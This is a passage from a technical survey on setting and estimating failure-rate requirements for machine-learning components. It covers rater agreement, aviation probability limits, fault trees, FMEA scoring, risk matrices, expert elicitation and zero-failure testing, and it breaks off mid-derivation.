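Experts can disagree about severity even after training together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by language models on five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their agreement on the severity of potential harm was 0.186, an estimate of the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. Averaging the three ratings would raise it only to 0.406. They disagreed more about replies on suicide than about those on attention disorders.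 More training would hardly remove the differences they described in interviews: one put avoiding direct harm first, another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and a third emphasised cultural context.

This measure can also be low when the replies are similar, because there is little real difference to detect. The typical deviation was about half a point on the five-point scale, which is less alarming. The correlation of 0.914 between severity and likelihood ratings is more serious for risk analysis. The psychiatrists seem to have formed one overall impression of danger and recorded it under both ratings, in which case multiplying the two scores would count it twice.

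Agreement was better for narrower questions. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, a physician and a pair of language models graded the severity of 20 statements. They gave the same grade to 14 and never differed by more than one grade, with a kappa of 0.63. The models were harsher at the top of the scale, where they graded seven statements critical and the physician agreed on three. With only 20 statements, the margin of error is wide, and the physician had also written the grading rules. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) broke the question down further. Eight raters assessed security threats to a payment system for AI agents by answering 21 questions about each threat, and a formula turned their answers into a severity band. The resulting band matched the original in 111 of 120 ratings.

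Discussing examples beforehand may also help raters agree. For *Code Red!* (2025), three authors extended the definitions and chose examples together before labelling 1,000 responses to harmful programming requests, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.95. Outside assessors would probably agree less because they didn't write the definitions, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to what they could expect. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders classified 1,331 AI incidents involving children. In a sample of 150, their agreement before discussion was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for how the system failed and for worst-case flags.

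Raters may also agree on which harms are worse even when they disagree on how severe each one is. Agreement on severity among the four raters in *DisaBench* was only 0.43 to 0.56, and their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4. But they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Their ratings would be a sound basis for deciding which problem to fix first, but not for a claim that uses a fixed threshold, such as "severity 3 or higher".

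Language models are not a neutral substitute for human raters. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores for counselling replies with two experts' judgements of whether each reply was harmful. Raw agreement was 78 to 87 per cent, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Most of the replies were harmful, so a judge who called nearly every reply harmful would often agree with the experts.

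For a claim like Zhao's, an assessor can recalculate the failure rate and its upper bound separately for each rater. If the service meets the 2.5 per cent limit with one psychiatrist's or billing expert's grades but exceeds it with another's, testing more conversations will not resolve the difference. The operator has to decide whose standard applies and write it into the failure criterion.

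## Setting a tolerable failure probability for the learned component

To turn a severity class into a reliability requirement for a component, engineers take the failure rate that regulators tolerate for that class and divide it among the parts that could cause the failure. If one of those parts is a learned component, they also have to translate its share into something a developer can measure, such as how often a detector misses an object in an image.

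### Aviation's tolerable rates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for certifying large aircraft, gives these limits:

| Severity class | Highest tolerable rate per flight hour | What the limit means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | May happen one or more times in the life of each aircraft |
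| Major | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | Unlikely in the life of any one aircraft, but may happen several times across many aircraft of the type |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | May happen a few times in the combined life of all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) | Should not happen in the combined life of all aircraft of the type |

Failures with no effect on safety have no rate limit. To calculate each average rate, engineers divide the number of times they expect a failure condition to occur over the life of all aircraft of one type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. For example, 500 aircraft that fly 60,000 hours each accumulate 30 million hours. A failure condition at its limit would occur in that fleet about 30,000 times if minor, 300 times if major, 3 times if hazardous and 0.03 times if catastrophic.

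The catastrophic limit comes from British work on certifying Concorde. The regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore required all system failures combined to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Checking that total directly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and limited each to an equal share, one per billion flight hours. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total rate.

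The FAA treats the limits as guidelines. Data on component failures are imprecise, so it accepts a calculated rate up to twice the limit for major conditions and three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic ones. A low calculated rate is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. The FAA does not ask for a numerical analysis for minor conditions.

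Some rules for calculating these rates matter particularly for cameras and other sensors. If a failure is dangerous only during landing, engineers must divide its probability per flight by one hour, because dividing by the length of a ten-hour flight would make a landing aid look ten times safer. They must also usually assume that the aircraft will meet any condition for which it is designed, such as flying on instruments in cloud. The developer of a camera system for such an aircraft therefore cannot use the rarity of cloud to justify a looser requirement.

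### Dividing the allowance among components

Engineers divide a limit on an event's probability among its causes by working backwards through a fault tree. Causes under an OR gate have to share the limit, because their probabilities roughly add. Under an AND gate, the probabilities of independent causes multiply, so each cause can be much more likely than the event.

Suppose a warning system may fail on at most 10 flights in a million. It fails if its display fails or if both of its cameras fail. An engineer might allow the display 1 failure per million flights and leave 9 per million for the pair of cameras. If the cameras fail independently, each may fail on 3 flights in 1,000, because 0.003 × 0.003 is 9 in a million. If the cameras always fail together, each may fail on only 9 flights in a million, a requirement more than 300 times stricter.

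Only probabilities multiply in this way, so engineers must first convert hourly rates into probabilities. In an example from the FAA, one part fails at a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, which gives a probability of 1 in 4 million over a 2.5-hour flight. A second part fails at a rate of 4 in a million per hour, but its failure can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has failed reaches about 1 in 250. The product is 1 in a billion per flight. The probabilities of the example's seven failure combinations add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is just within the limit for catastrophic failures. The design still does not comply, partly because a separate rule limits the probability of such a hidden failure to 1 in 1,000.

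ISO 26262, the standard for cars, also sets hourly targets, but only for random hardware failures. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO 26262* (2016) gives them as fewer than 10 dangerous failures per billion hours at integrity level D and fewer than 100 at level C. In its example of electric power steering, the circuit that drives the motor fails 28 times per billion hours. A check on the motor current catches 90 per cent of these failures, leaving 2.8. The level D limit of 10 also has to cover failures in all the other hardware. The paper warns that analysts tend to believe events are independent because the tree shows them separately.

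### From a minor rating to a miss rate per image

Pai applies top-down allocation to the camera system that warns pilots of a No Entry sign beside a taxiway. Its learned component includes a neural network that looks for the sign in each image and a fixed rule that combines the results from several images. The system can also brake the aircraft, but Pai considers only the warning.

Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves and slow down, so the warning is a backup in case they are distracted. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) therefore rates a failure of the warning as minor, with a limit of 0.001 per flight hour. The pilots' attention affects the calculation only through this rating. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate probabilities of crew error, so the fault tree includes no probability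 that the pilots brake too late, unlike the 3 in 10 used for the driver.

Dmitriev and colleagues allocated a probability of 0.0004 per flight to missed signs. This is within the limit even under the FAA's rule for failures that matter in only one phase of flight, which would allow 0.001 per flight for the whole warning function. They assumed an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so the limit per sign is half of 0.0004, or 0.0002. Pai uses this as the limit for each taxi operation in which a sign is present. The component may therefore miss at most 1 sign in 5,000.

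The network has 12 images in which to find the sign. It can detect a sign from 85 metres away, and the aircraft taxis at up to about 15.4 metres per second. At that speed, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at the maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, so the camera system has to process roughly ten images a second to give the network 12 images.

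The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. Let *q* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the 12 results are independent, the binomial formula gives

$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} q^{i}(1-q)^{12-i}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *i* misses. There are 792 ways to choose 7 images out of 12, so for *q* = 0.1 the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. The remaining terms add about 0.000003. The total is 0.00005, a quarter of the allowance.

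| Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign | Within the limit of 0.0002? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0000005 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.00005 | Yes |
| 0.124 | 0.0002 | At the limit |
| 0.20 | 0.004 | No |

Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, below the ceiling of 0.124. The margin is useful because doubling the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a missed sign nearly 80 times as likely.

The maximum tolerable miss rate also depends on how many detections are required to confirm a sign. If the rule required 5, the network could miss the sign in about 17 per cent of images, but if it required 7, the network could miss it in only about 8 per cent. Dmitriev and colleagues used a different formula and chose 5 detections and a miss rate of up to 19 per cent. Under the binomial formula, those settings give a failure probability of about 0.0004 per sign, twice the allowance.

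A looser rule also produces more false alarms. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 5 per cent of images of an empty taxiway, again independently. The probability of a false warning from 12 such images is about 0.00001 if the rule requires 6 detections, but nearly 0.0002 if it requires 5. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

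Pai's further requirement, that the share of misses in a set of 12 images should not exceed 0.187, is harder to apply. This limit is the expected number of misses (1.2) plus one standard deviation (about 1.04), all divided by 12. Three misses are enough to exceed it. A network with an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each image would exceed it in about 11 per cent of sets. The ratio is probably more useful as a warning sign than as a pass-or-fail limit.

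The last step is to decide how many images the developer needs for testing. A measured miss rate can differ from the true one by chance, and the gap between the requirement and the ceiling is 0.024. Pai allows an error *ε* of half that gap, 0.012, and accepts a probability *δ* of 0.001 that the error is larger. Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious bound that makes few assumptions about the data, gives the number of images *n*:

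$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^{2}} = \frac{7.6}{0.000288} \approx 26{,}400$$

Pai's exact figure is 26,393 images. The images have to be independent, so a developer could not reach that number by filming 2,200 signs and taking 12 consecutive images of each. As Pai notes, less cautious formulas need fewer images, and the usual normal approximation would need roughly 7,000.

### What the modest requirement depends on

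Here, a network that misses a sign in one image out of ten appears to meet a limit of 1 missed sign in 5,000. The improvement comes entirely from combining 12 images, and the formula assumes that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. But consecutive images show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same place. If a sign is so faded that the network misses it in every image, the component will miss it however many images the rule combines.

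Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that engineers may assume independence when they write the requirements, as long as they test the finished component on real sequences of images without that assumption. This is reasonable if they test the limit of 0.0002 per sign as well as the miss rate per image. Pai also calls the requirements the tolerable worst case, which is too strong for the miss rate per image, because clustered misses can cause more missed signs than independent ones at the same average rate.

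The calculation also assumes that the camera works, that no images are lost or corrupted on the way to the network, and that no other sign or object could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. The test images have to represent the airports, weather and light that the aircraft will encounter. If those conditions change over the years, the miss rate may change too.

Independence is even more important when the severity rating is higher. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras feed three separate channels, each with a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading. Loss of steering or wrong steering is catastrophic, so the limit is 1 in a billion. If the channels failed independently, each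 could fail once in 1,000 landings, which is the limit for a minor failure, and the system would still meet the catastrophic limit, because 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 is 1 in a billion.

The FAA's rules don't allow this shortcut. They treat any set of failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that the failures are independent, and a single failure must not cause a catastrophe. The three cameras view the same runway in the same light, so darkness could degrade all three channels together. In tests on simulated images, the network's squared error was about 16 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions, even though its training images included night scenes.

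Paul and colleagues use hazard tables that give each failure a severity and a required level of development rigour, and they do not rely on multiplying failure probabilities. They also require training data that cover all known input variations, and an announcement to the crew if the three channels disagree for ten cycles in a row. The disagreement check would miss an error that all three networks make in the same direction, because their outputs would still agree.

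### Adding performance weaknesses to the tree

A fault tree that lists only breakdowns would leave out darkness, because darkness does not break a camera or a computer. The *component fault and deficiency tree* also includes weaknesses such as poor vision in the dark. It extends the *component fault tree*, which, as *ArChes* (2021) explains, divides an ordinary fault tree into one small tree per component. Each small tree shows which failures can arrive at the component's inputs, arise inside it, and appear at its outputs. Engineers connect the trees in the same way as the components, and can reuse a component's tree in another system. The connected trees contain the same information as an ordinary fault tree.

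*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (Zeller, Siemens) adds two kinds of element to fault trees. A *deficiency* is a weakness in a component combined with the condition that triggers it, such as poor performance on dark images and a pedestrian at night. A *measure* is a safeguard against a failure or deficiency. Deficiencies go through the same AND and OR gates as breakdowns, so a minimal cut set can contain both. The method therefore covers both the faults addressed by ISO 26262 and the hazards addressed by a companion standard, ISO 21448, which arise when a system works as designed but its design is not good enough for the situation.

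Zeller tried the method on the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021, *PANORover*). The rover measures distances with ultrasonic sensors and detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network. Another component combines the two sources, and the rover brakes to avoid a collision. The analysis covered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. Engineers built a small tree for every component from the motors back to the sensors, then looked for the combinations of failures and deficiencies that lead to each hazard.

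One such combination might be a broken ultrasonic sensor and a network that misses pedestrians in the dark. The analysis can show that these two together cause a collision, and whether any measure would prevent it. It can also reveal a deficiency that causes a collision on its own. Even without knowing any probabilities, engineers can use these results to decide where to add a safeguard.

The rover study did not calculate how often a collision would happen. Zeller lists quantifying deficiencies as an open problem for which no approach was yet available, and suggests that Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others, might help. For the combination above, an analyst could estimate the probability of a breakdown from sensor records. To quantify the deficiency, the analyst would also need to estimate how often the rover meets a pedestrian in the dark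 and how often the network then misses the person. Zeller notes that it is sometimes better to show the weakness and its trigger as separate elements. The analyst could then estimate the two numbers separately and connect the darkness to any other component it affects.

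## Rating likelihood by expert judgement

An analyst cannot count a learned component's failures until it has gone through realistic tests or into service. To fill in the likelihood column before then, the analyst usually asks people who know the system to choose a rank on a scale or estimate a probability. Ranks are quicker, but they cannot fill the gaps in a fault tree such as the rover's, because a rank of 3 cannot meaningfully be multiplied by a probability.

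### Scores from 1 to 10

Many FMEA tables have three columns for scores. *Severity* (S) rates the effect of a failure, *occurrence* (O) rates how often it happens, and *detection* (D) rates how likely it is to go unnoticed until it does harm. Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The team multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* (RPN) between 1 and 1,000, then deals first with the failures that have the highest RPNs.

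Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, apply this scoring to a simplified clinic where a learned component marks tumours on scans and a physician interprets the result. They borrow the method from radiotherapy. Its occurrence scale starts at fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 and ends at more than 1 in 20. Its detection scale starts at a probability below 1 in 10,000 that a failure goes unnoticed and ends at one above 1 in 5. Three causes of a wrong output get these scores:

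| Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Input of a kind the model cannot handle | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

In the last row, occurrence is only 3 because the model should handle ordinary variation between scans fairly well. Severity is 8 because a missed tumour can lead to the wrong treatment. Detection is 10 because Mercolli and colleagues assume that no experienced specialist reviews the images before the treatment decision. They stress that the scores are illustrations and that a real clinic should not copy them.

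This calculation uses no measurements of the model. Mercolli and colleagues see that as an advantage, since a clinic can assume the worst about a product whose maker discloses little and plan its checks accordingly. If a specialist reviews every scan and the team lowers the detection score to 2, the RPN drops from 240 to 48. But the new score is only as accurate as the team's guess about how often specialists catch the model's errors.

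The ends of the scales are a problem for learned components. A detector that misses 6 per cent of tumours gets an occurrence score of 10, and so does one that misses 60 per cent. Pai's sign detector could miss one image in ten and still meet its requirement, yet it would get the worst score if the team counted failures per image.

### Scoring the development process

*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, scores the steps of development instead of the model's outputs. The method, from the self-driving lorry developer Torc Robotics, divides the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment, and lists ways each step can go wrong, with possible remedies. For example, a late data request can leave the model training on images from the wrong season, so the request should specify the season. An unrepresentative test set can make a model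 look more reliable than it is, so the team should also test under real conditions. The severity, occurrence, detection and RPN columns are the same as in any other FMEA.

This approach is practical because a manager can find out whether a data request was late, and a company that trains many models can record how often such problems happen. It also avoids having to divide a neural network into separate functions, which some of the practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues considered very difficult. They suggested listing development steps instead.

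However, the scores do not show how often the finished model will miss a pedestrian. The team has to choose a severity score without knowing whether an unrepresentative test set conceals a deadly weakness. Schmitt and colleagues leave a worked demonstration of the method's benefits to future work, so for now it is best used as a checklist.

### What multiplying ranks does

A failure that scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection has the same RPN, 40, as one that scores 2, 5 and 4, although the first may kill someone and the second is trivial. Quality Digest (2020) describes two manufacturing failures that both have an RPN of 240. One scores 10, 8 and 3, so inspectors catch most of the defects, but those they miss can kill a customer. The other scores 3, 8 and 10, so many defects reach customers but only mildly annoy them.

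Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplication makes sense only on a *ratio* scale, such as weight or probability. But the scores are ranks on an *ordinal* scale, which only puts things in order, like places in a race. The runner who comes second has not taken twice as long as the winner. Krisper argues that the FMEA severity scale is especially awkward because it ranks annoyances, lost functions and threats to safety together.

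The radiotherapy scale for occurrence shows how large the distortion can be. Its ten ranks cover roughly a 500-fold range of frequencies. If each step up the scale multiplies the frequency by the same factor, that factor is about two. Moving from rank 1 to rank 2 also doubles the RPN, but moving from rank 9 to rank 10 raises it by only 11 per cent.

On a scale like this, adding ranks comes closer to multiplying frequencies. The ASIL ratings for cars work this way, and Krisper notes that their scales are logarithmic. He still objects to the inputs, because engineers can rate exposure by how often a situation occurs or how long it lasts, and the choice can change the result.

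Multiplication also assumes that people judge each factor separately, which the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study apparently did not do.

### When a risk matrix does worse than chance

A *risk matrix* is a grid with classes of likelihood along one side, classes of severity along the other and a rating such as "low" or "high" in each cell. It needs no multiplication, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that it can still rank risks badly. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent. A matrix can also give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

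Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent". The first leak gets a medium rating because each spill is negligible, while the second gets a high one. But the first leak loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second.

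In Cox's worst case, severe hazards are always rarer than mild ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set it out with a matrix of four cells and the rule

$$\text{frequency} = z - \text{severity}$$

The matrix rates a hazard as high if both values are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose that *z* is 0.75 and that "high" means above 0.5 on either scale. Three hazards that follow the rule would compare like this:

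| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |

With these settings, every hazard rated medium has a smaller product than every hazard rated low. Using the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore give the wrong answer every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

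Vatanpour and colleagues expect severe hazards to be rarer than less severe ones in most practical uses of a risk matrix, because risk management has already made the worst events less common. Severe failures are probably also rarer in a learned component whose developers fix the most dangerous failures first.

They tested the concern on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, so the data met Cox's condition. Even so, every infection that the matrix rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection it rated low. The low category, however, included risks that differed a thousandfold. A reversal appeared only after they added four artificial data points that followed the trend in the real ones.

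They conclude that matrices can inform decisions but should not drive them. Their test is less stringent than it looks because they assigned the severity values themselves, in powers of ten from 10 to 100,000. Different values could have changed the calculated risks.

Poor design can add further errors. According to JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, most papers in a review of risk matrices used matrices with inconsistently coloured cells. Some red cells, which marked unacceptable risks, represented smaller risks than some yellow cells.

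### Using scores to order the work

In 2019, American and German industry bodies replaced the RPN in the car industry's main FMEA handbook with an *action priority* table, which assigns one of three priorities to each combination of scores. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number Scores?* explains that the team must act on a high priority, for instance by improving the controls, and should act on a medium one. SAE International (2021), which writes standards for vehicle engineers, has added the method to its own FMEA standard.

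The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, so a potentially fatal failure no longer ties with a trivial one. Quality Digest notes that the older practice already had a partial safeguard, because teams had to address any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 regardless of its RPN. The occurrence score is still a guess under both rules.

Scores can still help a team decide where to focus its effort. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare three ways of checking proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy, before treatment. Experts scored 44 failure modes as if there were no checks on individual patients' plans, then again for each of the three checks. Inspecting the machine's log files reduced the total risk score by 40.3 per cent, measuring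 the dose by 34.7 per cent, and recalculating the dose independently by 8.5 per cent.

Emert and colleagues acknowledge the problems with arithmetic on ranks and call their framework semi-quantitative, not probabilistic. Recalculation had the smallest effect overall but was essential for errors in the images and dose calculations, so they recommend combining the methods rather than choosing only the one with the largest effect.

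This is a reasonable use of the scores, since all three options share the same baseline and some of the experts' biases should cancel out. But a 40 per cent lower score does not mean 40 per cent fewer injured patients, and the gap between log files and measurement might have disappeared if the experts had spaced their ranks differently.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) keeps a risk matrix for weather warnings but bases it on probability forecasts, and provides a consistent method for evaluating the warnings. Forecasters can therefore compare their warnings with the weather that follows. An FMEA team that never defines "occasional" as a frequency cannot check its ratings this way.

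### Asking for probabilities

Krisper would abandon ranks altogether and ask experts for ranges and probability distributions. The answers can go straight into a fault tree, and later data can prove them wrong. But people tend to be too sure of their estimates and to stay close to the first number they think of. *Structured elicitation* is a set of procedures that tries to limit these errors. Methods vary, but a typical exercise has five steps:

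1. The analyst writes a question that a count could settle, such as "In 10,000 encounters with an adult crossing an unlit urban road, with the car travelling at up to 50 km/h, how many times will version 4 fail to signal in time for the car to stop?"
2. Each expert privately gives a low and a high value, and only then a best guess. An expert who starts with the best guess tends to set the range too close to it.
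3. The experts also answer test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers, such as the measured miss rates of earlier versions.
4. The experts compare their reasoning, then revise their estimates privately. The discussion can reveal that someone misread the question or knows about an overlooked weakness. Private revision makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague.
5. The analyst combines the estimates and keeps a record of the individual answers and the reasons for them.

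*Cooke's method*, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights each expert by their answers to the test questions. For every question, the expert gives a low value that the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45 per cent between the low value and the median, 45 per cent between the median and the high value, and 5 per cent above the high value.

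Let *p*ᵢ be these expected shares and *s*ᵢ the shares the expert actually achieves. The mismatch is

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

which is zero if the shares match exactly. The *calibration score* is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. To calculate it for *N* questions, the analyst compares 2*NI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

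Here are two invented experts who each answer ten test questions:

| Expert | Answers below the range | In the lower part | In the upper part | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B should have missed about one answer in ten but missed six. The method multiplies the calibration score by an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. Otherwise, an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. Even if B's information score were twice A's, B would get less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

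Most experts do badly on such tests. In papers published in 2017 and 2018, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and 2015. Of the 320 experts, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05, so their mismatches are unlikely to be due to chance.

Colson and Cooke calculated the experts' weights from some of the test questions and checked the combined estimates against the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and calibration alone was somewhat worse than with equal weights. Cooke was assessing his own method, but the comparison at least used questions with known answers.

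It is difficult to choose questions that test an expert's judgement of a learned component. An expert who accurately estimated the miss rates of the last three versions may be wrong about a retrained model with different weaknesses. Accurately estimating failure rates of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 is also weak evidence that the expert can tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million.

### Pooling estimates that differ a thousandfold

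Suppose three experts estimate the probability that a detector will miss a pedestrian in one encounter as 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001. The arithmetic mean (the sum divided by three) is about 0.00037, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is about 0.000046. Over a million encounters, the expected number of misses is about 367 using the arithmetic mean and about 46 using the geometric mean, so the choice of average changes the estimate about eightfold.

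The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most pessimistic expert's estimate. If the third expert lowered their estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall by a factor of ten.

If one of the three experts is right and the analyst has no idea which, the probability of a miss in the next encounter is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. The geometric mean is more suitable if all three are estimating the same quantity and are equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. The arithmetic mean is usually safer for a dangerous failure, because one very low estimate cannot cancel out another expert's high one.

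Neither average shows that the experts disagree by a factor of 1,000. An analyst can run the fault tree with each estimate in turn to see whether the disagreement matters. If the system meets its target at 0.0001 but not at 0.001, the team should ask the first expert why their figure is higher before averaging the estimates. Even if the experts agreed, their estimate could be wrong, since all three may have read the same test report.

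### General-purpose models

Estimating likelihood is even harder for a model that people can use for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues asked their 30 interviewees about FMEA and a second method, *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which does not rate likelihood. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controllers receive. Next, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe and what could cause that. In the car, for example, a command to brake could be missing, unnecessary or too late.

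The interviewees thought STPA was better than FMEA at accounting for the people and other systems around a model, but expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams. One product manager described both methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions, since the interviewees were not safety engineers and heard only a five-minute introduction to each method, with a car tyre and a surgical technique as the examples. A team can use STPA to find hazards without guessing a number, but it will still need a number if it has to compare a risk with a limit.

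Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to provide such numbers by adapting the methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors work through a list of a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, together with the areas of society it could affect. For each, they describe how harm could come about and divide the path into steps. A simple path for misuse might be

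$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{misuse})$$

Assessors use whatever evidence exists for each step of a scenario. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, that figure would be partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to do the same. The assessors then place the likelihood of the whole scenario over a stated period in one of nine bands, most of which span a factor of ten. They also choose one of six severity bands, from one death to 500 million or more, and use a table to convert the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

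When a team does the assessment, its members first make independent estimates. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their assumptions and may revise their estimates. They do not have to agree, and the framework uses the highest estimate remaining after this discussion. This guards against underestimating a risk, but the result is deliberately pessimistic, so it should not be compared directly with a measured failure rate.

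Probability bands avoid the unjustified precision of a figure such as 0.0137, but multiplying the bands along a path compounds their uncertainty. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the whole path has a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

The bands also need correcting. The table of examples puts throwing a double six three times in a row between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, although the true probability is 1 in 46,656. No band covers the range between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, which includes aviation's limit of 1 in a billion. The tool was still in early user testing, and both mistakes are easy to fix.

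The conversion to risk levels can rank a risk with fewer expected deaths above one with more, the kind of weakness Cox described. A 50 per cent chance of 600 deaths (300 expected deaths) gets level 5, while a 1 in 50 million chance of 500 million deaths (10 expected deaths) gets level 6. Wisakanto and colleagues argue for precaution where the stakes are that high, but a reader who sees only the two levels cannot tell how much of the difference comes from that precaution.

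Wisakanto and colleagues accept that different teams may assign different levels, and that estimates for unprecedented events are hard to validate. They see the written reasoning as the main benefit, because it lets others challenge a particular assumption.

In surveys, experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers. One group estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Opinions also varied widely within each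 group, with means of about 16 and 19 per cent, far above the medians.

A narrower question produces estimates that are easier to examine. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual risk that people would cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that killed more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if strong safeguards were also in place.

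No one can yet check those probabilities, but the experts had also predicted when a model would reach that level on the test. Most expected it to happen after 2030. When the institute had current models tested, one had already reached that level.

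## Estimating failure rates from tests and operation

Once a version of a learned component exists, engineers can count its failures instead of asking experts to predict them. If failures are rare, a test may well end without one. The failure probability could still be above zero, so engineers use the length of the test to calculate how high it could plausibly be.

### Tests without failures

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails with probability *p* on each demand, and the demands are independent. Its probability of getting through *n* demands without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find out how many demands are enough, the engineer sets this to 5 per cent and solves for *n*:

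$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

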